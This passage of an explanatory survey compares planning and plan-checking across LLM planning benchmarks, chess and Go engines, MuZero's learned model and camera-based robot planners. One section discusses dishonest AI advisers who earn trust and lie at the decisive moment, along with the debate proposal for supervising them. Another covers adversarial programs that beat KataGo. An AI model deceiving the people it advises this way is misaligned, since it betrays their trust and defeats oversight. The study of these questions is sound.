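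Each further decimal place in an estimate of a plan's chance of success takes a hundred times as many simulation runs. Telling whether that chance is a hundredth of a percentage point above or below one half would take around 100 million runs. Rare disasters are a bigger practical problem. If a plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 runs won't contain one.

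The judge should also use new random runs to avoid the bias known as the optimizer's curse. If a planner estimates 1,000 equally good plans with 10,000 runs each and picks the one with the highest estimate, that plan will look up to 1.6 percentage points too good. Sampling helps the planner much less than the judge. Littman and colleagues caution that simulation isn't known to make finding a nearly optimal plan any easier in the worst case.

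### Language models as planners

Language models write plans without running a systematic search like a classical planner's. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tests them with PlanBench, a collection of planning puzzles that a program can grade. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave ten ordinary language models 600 puzzles about stacking three to five blocks, and the best solved 62.6%. When the same puzzles had misleading or meaningless names for the actions and facts, none of the ten reached 5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had extra training in reasoning, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. A classical planner solved all of them in about an eighth of a second each.

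The disguise changes only the words and keeps the rules and solutions the same, so it makes no difference to a classical planner. The large drop in performance suggests that the models relied on what words like "stack" usually mean.

PlanBench's block puzzles need at most 16 steps, so Corrêa and colleagues built a harder test with 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle. Some have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The researchers checked every plan with VAL and didn't let the models use tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the best of three classical planners, solved 234 with half an hour for each task. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, which may have helped. But in the four kinds of puzzle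 it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names.

Language models have caught up with specialised planners on this test, but they use far more computing power. The planners failed on about a third of the tasks even though they had the exact rules.

Scores on PlanBench itself depend a lot on the model and the set-up. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3 Flash alone solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four PlanBench sets. GPT-5.4 alone solved only 7% to 49%, but 90% to 100% when it translated the problems into PDDL and a classical planner did the search. These scores are less certain than those of Corrêa and colleagues because another language model graded the plans by comparing them with a reference answer, a method La Malfa and colleagues themselves call brittle.

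### Adding an exact checker

A language model can also propose plans for a program to check. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the model writes a plan, VAL checks it and sends back the errors, and the model tries again. With the models of that time, the loop solved 82% of the block puzzles within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the disguised ones. VAL can accept a good plan only if the model proposes one, and with disguised names the models rarely did.

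Valmeekam and colleagues then ran the loop with o1-preview on harder problems. Each round is another attempt, so some of the gain comes from trying more often. The last column shows what the success rate would be after the same number of attempts without feedback if all the problems in a set were equally hard. This is an upper bound, because repeated attempts achieve less when some problems are harder than others.

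| Problem | One attempt | Loop with checker | Ceiling for attempts without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking, 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% (7 rounds) | 85% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% (7 rounds) | 61% |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% (10 rounds) | 65% |

In block stacking, the loop did clearly better than the ceiling, so the error messages must have helped o1-preview find better plans. In Sokoban, the loop fell well short of the ceiling, probably because o1-preview could not solve some of the puzzles however often it tried.

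Even a very easy check is useful only if the checker carries it out exactly. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 checked its own answers to a problem like map colouring, where a checker only has to make sure that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. When it criticised its own work in a loop, the results were worse than its first attempts because it threw away correct answers. Newer models are probably much better at checking, since GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the test by Corrêa and colleagues, which would be difficult without keeping track of the state.

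No plan checker can verify a claim that a puzzle has no solution, because there is no plan to check. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible block puzzles. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54, all of which VAL would reject. When solvable puzzles used random names, it wrongly called 11.5% of them impossible, which VAL could not detect.

### Who writes the rules?

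A plan that VAL accepts is correct according to the rules in the file. Someone has to write those rules, and people have to agree on what they mean. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that they could build VAL only once the competition had settled what counts as a valid plan. Howey and colleagues add that some real goals are political, ambiguous or secret, and no planning language can express them.

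Language models can now write much of the PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. All six got more than 92% right, and the best got 96%. That is good enough most of the time, but a mistake in the goal is hard to notice later because VAL will accept a plan that reaches the wrong goal. Mistakes in the action rules are hard to notice for the same reason when a language model writes them, as in the system by La Malfa and colleagues.

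Classical planning also assumes that nothing changes unless the planner acts. There is no opponent, as in chess, and no website that changes while a language model is using it. In the delivery puzzle, the truck can drive from Paris to London because the rules list the two cities as connected. VAL would accept the trip even if nobody had booked the Channel crossing, so the judge would have to notice the missing booking on its own.

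## Board games and video games

Chess and Go, like logistics puzzles, have complete rules, so a plan can't fail because of an overlooked real-world detail such as an unbooked Channel crossing. A beginner and a world champion can both say exactly what the board will look like after any move, so both have a perfect world model. Yet a beginner who sees the champion's next move usually can't tell whether it wins or loses. A plan checker like VAL wouldn't help, since it could only confirm that the move is legal.

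### Why an opponent makes checking expensive

The plan for the three-block puzzle is a list of six actions, but a plan in chess needs an answer to everything the opponent might do. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If White claims to force checkmate in three moves, the judge has to consider about 30 replies to each of White's first two moves, or about 900 lines. If the mate takes eleven moves, there are about 590 trillion lines. People can still check some long attacks, because a player in check often has only one or two legal replies.

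No method avoids this growth in general. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time it takes to work out who wins at chess grows exponentially with the size of the board.

Most chess positions are far from checkmate, so players and programs look a limited number of turns ahead and estimate who is better off in the positions they reach. The world model is still exact, but the estimate can be wrong.

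A planner can help the judge check a plan with much less computation by saying which moves to look at first. Many chess programs use alpha-beta search, which drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. A search eight turns ahead, four for each player, has about 656 billion final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that a search that always tries the best move first needs to look at only about 1.6 million of them to get the same answer. A planner who has already found the best moves can give the judge this order. The judge doesn't have to trust the planner, because a bad order makes alpha-beta slower but never changes its answer.

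At 70 million positions a second, the full search takes 2.6 hours and the well-ordered one takes a fortieth of a second. Checking takes far less computation than planning here, as Christiano would expect. But a person checking one position per second would still need 19 days without sleep to check one move.

### What search adds to a chess program

Scoring positions more accurately can make up for searching fewer of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known example, AlphaZero, a program developed at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaZero is given the rules and learns everything else by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, as a first guess at which moves are good, and a value that estimates the result of the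 game.

Monte Carlo tree search uses both. At every position $s$ on its way down the tree, it follows the move $a$ with the highest sum

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $c$ is a constant, for example 1.5. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has an average value of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5, and the search has tried it 60 times, so its sum is 0.32. Another has an average value of 0.1 and a probability of 0.2, but the search has tried it only nine times, so its sum is 0.40 and the search tries it next.

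After each game, the network learns to predict the result and to give high probabilities to the moves the search visited most, so the next search starts from better guesses.

Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, which scored positions with a formula that people had written and tuned by hand. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many. With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. Stockfish, now the strongest chess program, has since combined its very fast search with a neural network that scores positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating in April 2026 as 3652, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

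Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 76% of the available points. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days and measured its strength with different amounts of search. The network and the rules stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of search.

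| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search added almost 1,600 rating points, about the difference between a club player and the best programs of a few years ago. Each tenfold increase in search added less than the one before, partly because strong programs draw most of their games, which narrows the rating gaps between them. Braun explains that the network may at first prefer a move that wins a pawn, but the search then finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply, lowers the move's value and spends more of its visits on safer moves.

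### Chess without explicit search

Some of this search can be done long before the game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in positions from ten million human games. The resulting 15 billion ratings would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a network to predict the ratings and had it play the move with the highest prediction, without searching. It was rated 2895 in fast online games against people but only 2299 against other programs, possibly because programs take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes.

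In the same tournament, AlphaZero's value network rated 1992 on its own and 2470 with a search of 400 simulations. Leela's rating rose from 2418 to 2858 with search. In both cases, a few hundred simulations added 440 to 480 points.

Searchless play has improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 2466 on the same scale, with about a third of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' largest network needed. A version that runs the network once per move reached 2374 with less than 2% of that computation. Search still helps. When Leela's developers put the new network into the full program, Leela gained more than 100 points and beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-program cup.

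It is less clear whether such networks play like grandmasters without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that this description goes further than the evidence. Online ratings are well above ordinary tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in long games, where a person has time to think. "Searchless" also means only that no program searches a tree of moves, and the paper cites evidence that such networks look ahead to future moves in their internal computations.

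A network without search can also play badly when it's winning. Ruoss and colleagues' network often gave several moves the top score, because Stockfish's ratings stop at 100%. It sometimes switched between ways of winning without finishing any. They had to use Stockfish to pick a move in such positions.

Miłosz and colleagues also found that a network can get better at solving puzzles while getting worse at playing. Training a network on tactical puzzles alone produced the largest puzzle gains in their study but lowered its rating by about 260 points. Anyone solving a puzzle knows that there is a winning move to find, but a judge looking at an ordinary position doesn't know whether there is one.

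More training can replace search during play at a fairly regular rate. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes and tested them with different amounts of search. With ten times as much computation in training, a program needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single evaluation of the position.

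Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. He noticed that the same odds arise in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that playing Hex may consist of having a pool of strategies and picking the best one, though he says the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work that found similar growth in strength with computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

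When a strong player sees at a glance that a move is bad, they are using search they did years ago, in thousands of games. A judge without that experience has to do the search now or find someone who has already done it.

### Advisers who may be lying

In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested using chess to test whether people could rely on help from AI systems they don't trust. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from several players who are better than both. Some of the advisers are honest, while others secretly want the weak player to lose. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong played a few games like this later that year, too few to show how often the honest advisers prevail.

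Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, the advisers disagree on every one, and a single bad move loses. A player who recognises the honest advice 95% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through the game. At 99%, the chance is 67%. A clever liar could also agree with the honest adviser for most of the game, gain the player's trust, and lie once when it matters most.

The player can do better by making the advisers play out their disagreement. If the honest adviser says that a move loses a rook and the liar denies it, they can continue the game on a spare board, with the liar moving for the player and the honest adviser moving for the opponent. After eight turns the player has to judge one position instead of the 1.6 million in the well-ordered search, and can easily see whether a rook is missing. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems with similar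 contests, which they called debate.

Playing the moves out on a spare board only works if the final position is easier to judge than the first one. If the bad move just weakens a pawn slightly, the player may understand no more after eight turns than before. The method also requires at least one honest adviser who plays about as well as the dishonest one. The spare board is a perfect simulator that both advisers accept, and few other fields have one.

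### Taking the rules away from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the next position, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented MuZero, a program that replaces the rules in all three roles with a neural network that learns from experience. Since MuZero's search is very similar to AlphaZero's, comparing the two comes close to testing the effect of changing only the world model.

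MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

The next part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The last part takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does:

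$$(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

To look three moves ahead, the search applies $g$ three times and does not need to reconstruct the board. In training, the program runs the model through five consecutive actions from a real game and compares its predictions with the rewards, results and search choices from that game. Training does not reward the model for getting the positions of the pieces right.

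MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, despite using less computation per position. In Go, its learned model was trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but MuZero played about as well as a program that had the exact rules even when both searched for ten seconds.

Having to learn the rules therefore barely hurt MuZero's play in these games. But it still used the real rules in its training games to determine the winner and the legal moves in the actual position. Only its search had to work without them. MuZero also played a huge number of games, so it had many chances to learn how pieces move.

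### Predicting only what matters

MuZero's model is an attempt at value equivalence, the idea that a model is good enough if it gives the correct value for the strategies that matter to the planner. Such a model can be wrong about everything else. Dann and colleagues' model, for example, leaves out the static on a television.

The heater example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the only plan to evaluate is never to heat. A model with the right heat-loss rate but a heater that adds 8 degrees an hour instead of 5 predicts this plan's cost exactly, because the heater never runs. If we add a plan that heats only in the last hour, the model predicts a cost of 7.76, but the real cost is 10.76. Any model that scores both plans correctly must have the right heater strength. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which fewer models qualify as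 the set of strategies and value functions they must handle grows, until only the true model is left.

A planner can work with a model that is accurate only for the strategies it favours, but a judge may have to evaluate any plan a planner proposes, so it needs a model that is accurate for many more strategies.

### Where planning helped MuZero

MuZero plans at several points. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched off planning at each point in turn. They tested eight tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated robots. They scaled scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

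| Where the program used a deep search | Median result |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead when learning) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the network better examples to imitate and more useful games to learn from. Search after training added little in most tasks. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a simulated robot that has to swing itself upright, depended on it.

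The search didn't have to be deep either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps ahead during training, the program still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. They suggest that many popular test environments may not need much careful reasoning, including some that seem to.

Giving the trained programs 625 simulations per action, more than ten times the usual number in most tasks, lowered the median result by 4.7 points, perhaps because small errors in the learned model add up. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator helped by only about 2 points on the median task. It more than doubled the score in Ms. Pac-Man, but there the simulator gave the program information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

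Breadth-first search tries every action in turn, ignoring the network's estimates of which ones are promising. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. The program that did this played much worse than one that didn't search at all. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even with the exact simulator.

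The world model was perfect here, so the failure was in scoring. The network had learned good values for situations it often reached, but its values for unusual actions could be far too high. Trying every action let the search choose one of these overvalued actions, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. MuZero's normal search mostly avoids this problem by rarely visiting actions to which the network assigns low probability.

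Search after training added almost 1,600 rating points in Braun's chess experiment and only a few points in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. The two scales aren't comparable, but search probably did matter more in chess. A chess opponent looks for the one move that refutes yours, and a network that has never seen the position can easily miss it. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man don't plan against the player in the same way, and similar situations come up often. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw the same contrast with MuZero. More search kept making it stronger in Go, but in Atari video games the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. They suspected that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

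### Asking MuZero's model about someone else's plan

MuZero's learned model supports superhuman play. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well such a model can judge a strategy by predicting its value. The researchers trained 30 MuZero programs on Cart Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned in the real game.

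The model's predictions for the program's own strategy were almost perfect a step or two ahead, but the errors grew as it predicted further ahead. The model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the strategy that had produced its training data.

MuZero's model was less accurate at evaluating other strategies. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and of eight in Cart Pole. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its value. They also used models from early in training to evaluate strategies that the same program developed later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors.

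That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model to judge plans. If a planner finds a strategy much better than any in the model's training data, the model may rate it poorly, and searching longer with the same model won't correct the mistake. The model may also rate a bad strategy highly.

He and colleagues then ran the search without using the network to pick out promising actions. They also replaced the learned values with the results of random play inside the model, so that the outcome depended on the model's own predictions. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the exact rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the network guided the search again, the search stayed close to what MuZero would have done anyway, where the model was more accurate.

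The experiment covered three fairly simple games with no opponent, so it can't show how well MuZero's model of chess or Go would evaluate a plan that didn't come from MuZero. The result on long searches in Go is encouraging, but the network also guided those searches. A judge that has the actual rules avoids this weakness when predicting positions, but its scores for unusual positions can still be badly wrong, as Go players found out.

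### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a free Go program, plays well above the level of the best humans when it uses 4,096 simulations per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that won 97% of its games against KataGo at this setting. Training the attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker loses to amateurs.

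The attacker wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo has the exact rules and searches extensively, so the failure comes from its estimates, which are badly wrong for positions with these rings.

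More search helped only a little. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million simulations per move, and 72% when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker had an important advantage because its search could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Go's rules don't determine which move an opponent will choose, so a program that plays against itself usually models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does. Wang and colleagues in effect ran a swap test on this prediction, using an earlier attacker that tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. When KataGo searched with only eight simulations per move, the attacker won 15% of games if it predicted KataGo's moves without search and 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly.

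In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding a small share of training games that started from positions with such rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training, a new version of the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after further rounds of repair, another attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Each repair seems to make attacks harder and more computationally demanding, but none has ended them.

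In these games KataGo is like a strong judge, and the attacker is like a weaker planner who has studied the judge's scores. The attacker can't play good Go, but it searches for positions that KataGo rates too highly. A judge can therefore be much better than the planner on ordinary plans and still approve a terrible one, if the planner can practise against the judge. A planner who had to guess at the judge's reactions would have a much harder time. The attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs.

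One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make it unbeatable. Other players have since used the trick against several more programs.

Two strong Go programs that learned by playing themselves seem to share a blind spot about rings of stones, so one might confirm the other's mistake when a judge uses it for a second opinion. An amateur would lose to either program but can see that the ring is about to be captured.

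## Robot arms that plan from camera images

KataGo misjudged positions even though it had the exact rules of Go. A robot arm that plans from camera images doesn't start with such rules. It has to learn from recordings how its view will change when it moves, then find movements that lead to a target view. Researchers mostly test such planners in simulators, which makes swap tests easy. They can return a simulated robot to its starting position any number of times, so they can carry out every plan the search considered and see which ones work. They can also give the planner the simulator itself as a perfect world model.

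### Planning towards a picture

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that many later studies have analyzed. The planner receives one picture of the current scene and one of the goal. DINOv2, a vision network that Meta trained on a large collection of photographs, divides each picture into 256 squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Together, these lists are the picture's encoding.

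The world model is another network that predicts the encoding of the next picture from an action and the encodings of the last few pictures. Zhou and colleagues train it on recorded movements by comparing each prediction with the encoding of the picture that actually followed. The recordings don't need rewards or labels for what the robot was trying to do. To predict several steps ahead, the network takes its own predictions as input.

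The score of a plan is

$$C = \|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$$

Here $\hat z_T$ is the predicted encoding at the end of the plan and $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal picture, so the score $C$ is the squared distance between them. The cross-entropy method searches for the plan with the lowest score, and the planner repeats the search as the robot moves, as in MPC. Unlike MuZero, which learns its values from the results of games, DINO-WM can pursue any goal that someone can photograph, as long as a smaller distance between encodings means progress towards the goal.

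Terver, Yang and colleagues tested many variants of this design, changing one component at a time, and combined the best choices in a planner called JEPA-WM (*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, 2025). JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, Yann LeCun's proposed design in which a network predicts encodings instead of pictures. JEPA-WM did better than DINO-WM on all eight of their tests, for example 79% against 64% on Wall, where a dot must pass through the only door in a wall.

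The cross-entropy method was the best search overall. Methods that change the plan in whichever direction lowers the score $C$ fastest did best on simple arm movements that head straight for the goal. They did very badly in mazes, where the right path often leads away from the goal at first.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used a similar planner to control real robot arms. The researchers trained its world model on less than 62 hours of recordings of one type of arm and tested it in two laboratories that don't appear in the recordings. The arm reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 16 of 20 attempts, and did the same with a box in 13 of 20. For these longer tasks, the researchers gave the planner two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. The first showed the hand gripping the object, and the second showed the object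 near its destination.

Assran and colleagues also ran the search with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, and the arm never got the cup to the right place. But the two planners differed in search as well as prediction, because Cosmos had only a tenth as many samples. Even so, it took four minutes to plan each action, while their own model took 16 seconds. They expect both prediction and search to get harder in longer plans, since prediction errors build up and the search has many more plans to cover.

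### Search failures and scoring failures

Jia and colleagues identified which part caused individual failures of DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. One of their test environments was PushT, a simulated table on which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target position. To make a task, they took a 30-step stretch of a recorded demonstration, replayed it in the simulator and used the last image as the goal. The demonstration's movements serve as the known working plan in the test for search failures described earlier.

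The researchers checked this method by running candidate plans in the simulator. DINO-WM failed 20 of 64 practice tasks. For each task, they recorded 900 of the 9,000 plans that the search had considered and ran them all. In 17 of the failures, none of the 900 plans worked, and the known plan scored better than all of them. In the other three, at least one of the 900 worked, but a bad plan scored better than the known one. The two methods therefore agreed on every failure.

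On 96 more PushT tasks, from recordings neither model had seen in training, DINO-WM failed 34 times, and 29 of these were search failures. JEPA-WM failed 28 times, and 23 of these were search failures. On Wall, 19 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were search failures.

The result was the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, turns on taps and moves objects. DINO-WM failed 67 of 112 tasks. None of the 67 was a search failure, because each time the search had found a plan that scored at least as well as the known plan.

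Scoring can fail because the score is bad or because the predictions it relies on are bad. To find out which, Jia and colleagues applied the same score to images of the plans' real outcomes. They used the AUROC to measure how well it separated successful plans from failed ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5. The AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones.

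The distance to the goal picture was therefore a good score for these tasks, but the world model's prediction errors made it unreliable. The known plan ends exactly at the goal, so its real distance is zero, but the model predicted 0.58. It predicted 0.32 for the plans that the search chose, whose real distance was typically more than twice as high as predicted. Within a single task, the predicted distance ranked a successful plan ahead of a failed one only 25% of the time, much worse than chance. This is probably another case of the optimizer's curse.

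If this diagnosis is right, a larger search should help on PushT but not on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger and counted the tasks each planner solved.

| | PushT, of 96 | Metaworld, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, usual search | 62 | 45 |
| DINO-WM, four times larger | 70 | 43 |
| JEPA-WM, usual search | 68 | 27 |
| JEPA-WM, four times larger | 70 | 34 |

DINO-WM behaved as expected, but JEPA-WM gained more on Metaworld than on PushT, although a gain of seven tasks could easily be chance. The predicted scores of the chosen plans fit the diagnosis better. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a better predicted score in 108 of the 112 tasks, but better predicted scores did not go with better real outcomes for either model. On PushT, better predicted scores did go with better real outcomes, clearly for DINO-WM and less clearly for JEPA-WM.

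### Making only the world model worse

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that world model quality causes it. Jia and colleagues therefore kept the PushT tasks, score and search the same and damaged only the world model, by rounding the numbers in the predicting network to fewer bits. The first two columns of results show the share of failures that were scoring failures on 32 practice tasks. The last two show how many of 96 new tasks the planner solved when its search started from recorded movements.

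| Bits per number | DINO-WM, scoring failures | JEPA-WM, scoring failures | DINO-WM, solved | JEPA-WM, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 22% | 33% | 86 | 85 |
| 6 | 80% | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 5 | 90% | 38% | 44 | 86 |
| 4 | 91% | 73% | 6 | 67 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The shares for JEPA-WM vary widely because it failed few of the 32 tasks at higher precision. Still, changing just the world model took both planners from mostly search failures to only scoring failures. Doubling the distance to the goal had a similar effect, turning half of DINO-WM's failures on PushT into scoring failures.

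Whether prediction or search is the hard part therefore depends on how good the world model is, even for the same task. With a poor model, better prediction helps most. Once the model is good enough, most of the remaining failures happen because the search never found a plan that works, and improving prediction further does little.

### Giving the planner a perfect world model

Gao and colleagues made the opposite change by replacing the learned model with the simulator. The learned model was *LeWorldModel*, a small world model that learns its own encoding from pixels. In Two-Room, a dot must reach a goal that may lie behind a wall with a doorway. In Cube, a robot arm must move a block. Each test had 600 episodes. With the simulator's perfect predictions, success on Cube rose from 66.2% to 76.8%, but success on Two-Room fell from 87.7% to 85.5%.

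Gao and colleagues conclude that the search is the bottleneck, after looking at the last batch of plans at two points in each episode. In 86 of the 87 failures on Two-Room and 127 of the 139 on Cube, neither batch contained a plan that reached the goal. When a batch did contain such plans, they made up well over 90% of it, and one of them almost always had the best score.

That conclusion may attribute a fault in the score to the search. The cross-entropy method concentrates on the plans that score best, and in Two-Room those can be bad plans. A dot just across the wall from the goal looks close to it in the image, but may have to travel a long way round through the door. The search can therefore settle on plans that leave the dot at the wall, and end with no good plan in its batch.

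*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports an experiment that changed the score but kept the world model and the search. The new score is a network trained on recordings to estimate how many steps remain to the goal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, changed only the amount of search. The table lists these tests, which all use LeWorldModel on Two-Room. Each study has its own episodes, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

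| Change to the planner on Two-Room | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions (Gao and colleagues) | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| Search cut to 30% of its size (Li and colleagues) | 91% | 91% |
| Score that estimates remaining steps, goal 25 steps away (*Reinforced Planning*) | 84.0% | 100% |
| The same new score, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| Trained search added to the new score, goal 100 steps away | 73.0% | 99.3% |

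A better score removed every failure at 25 steps and most of them at 100, while perfect prediction and a different number of samples made little difference. A better search procedure then removed nearly all the remaining failures. Gao and colleagues also reached 99.2% success with the learned world model by starting the search from a similar recorded movement and adding a second score trained on demonstrations. But with another world model, PLDM, the new score made no real difference at 100 steps, with success at 52.0% before and 49.3% after.

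*Reinforced Planning* also proves that perfect prediction can't guarantee a good measure of distance. Suppose a model encodes the robot's position as two numbers, its distance east and its distance north, both in metres. From the starting point, a goal one metre east is closer than a goal two metres north. Another model might record the distance east in tenths of a metre. Its predictions are just as exact, but the eastern goal is now at a distance of 10 and the northern one at a distance of 2, so the northern goal counts as closer.

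Researchers can also remove prediction errors without a new search by carrying out the planner's candidates and scoring the resulting pictures. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* reports this test for JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, with 144 episodes per task. It rates how well the score chooses among candidates, where 0 means always picking the best one and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. For JEPA-WM's final candidates, using real pictures instead of predicted ones improved the result from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, a simulated maze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT. The poor choices in the maze came mostly from prediction errors, while on PushT the distance itself couldn't distinguish the final candidates very well, even with real pictures.

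In the maze, though, the bad choices mattered little. After a small search, 90% of the final batches contained a plan that worked, and the planner, choosing by score, picked a working plan in 56% of episodes. A larger search raised the success rate of a single plan to 77%, and replanning after every action raised the success rate to 91%. A planner that can correct itself doesn't have to choose well each time, but this doesn't help a judge who must approve a whole plan before anyone acts on it.

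On Metaworld, even the real images hardly improved the choice of plan. The AUROC of 0.94 came from different tasks, so the two results need not conflict. Jia and colleagues had shortened their tasks so that a plan could reach the goal, but here none of the planner's candidates could reach it within the horizon.

### Goals beyond the horizon

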